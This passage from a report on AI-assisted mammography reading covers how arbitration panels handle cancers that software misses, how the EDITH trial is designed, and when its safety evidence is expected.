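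But panels are also inconsistent without software. When shown two human opinions, they dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers, slightly more than the 24 they dismissed with software. They also recalled 21 women whose cancers the service had failed to find at the time. The cancers that the software missed were probably among the less obvious ones, on which two panels can easily differ, so the panels might have dismissed several of the 11 whichever opinions they were shown.

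Replacing the second reader with software can also cause such losses without influencing anyone's judgement. One of the two centres sent a case to arbitration only if its readers disagreed, so a woman went straight for further tests if both people saw a tumour. If software takes the second person's place and misses a tumour that the first reader saw, the case goes to a panel, which could wrongly dismiss it.

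The cautious version simulated in GEMINI avoids part of this problem. If the first reader is suspicious and the software is not, a second person reads the examination in the ordinary way before any arbitration. *Artificial intelligence as supporting reader in breast screening* (2023) tested a similar design on 280,594 old cases, with software as the second reader only when it agreed with the first. Simulating this design requires less guesswork because the records already contain a second person's opinion on every disputed case. But those second readers did not know that anyone disagreed. In live use, they would read only disputed examinations, so they would know that either a colleague or the software had found something.

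### Official recommendations and the EDITH trial

Kelly and colleagues point out that the NHS programme requires two human readers, so replacing one with software would need a change in national guidelines. It would also need changes to the programme's computer system, which could not automatically record the software's results at the time of their study. According to *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, the European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer recommends double reading for women aged 50 to 69, with consensus or arbitration when readers disagree.

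A much larger British trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), may show whether the NHS should change its rule. The University of Cambridge, which leads the trial with the University of Warwick, announced its start on 23 November 2026. Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* that nearly 700,000 women will take part at 30 sites, beginning in Cambridgeshire, and that the trial has £10 million of public funding. It will last three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

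EDITH will test whether one specialist and software can do the work of two specialists on most mammograms. Women routinely screened at participating sites will take part unless they opt out (Faisal, 2026, *NHS Launches the World's Largest AI Breast Screening Trial*). HospiMedica's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* reports that the trial will compare different AI tools. At least one radiologist will still read every examination. The researchers will assess whether the software can flag suspicious areas that people easily overlook, and whether it makes reading more efficient without lowering standards. The NHS will change its practice only if reading with software proves as safe and effective as the present system.

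Because of its size, EDITH could provide much more evidence about the software's misses than any study so far. At the English detection rate of 9.0 per 1,000, screening 700,000 women would find about 6,300 cancers. In Stockholm the software failed to flag 23 of 269 cancers. At that rate, EDITH would include about 270 such cancers even if software read only half of the examinations, compared with about 20 in Warren's study. That would be enough to measure how often panels dismiss a cancer that only a person has flagged, provided the sites record each reader's decision separately and whether the first reader or the panel saw the software's output before deciding.

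In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the start of recruitment to EDITH but warns that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Warren and colleagues put the British shortfall at 30%, with a forecast of 40% by 2028. The evidence on safety will not be complete until late 2032, because women who join near the end of the trial's three years, in late 2029, will not be due for their next screen until then, and researchers must count the interval cancers up to that point.
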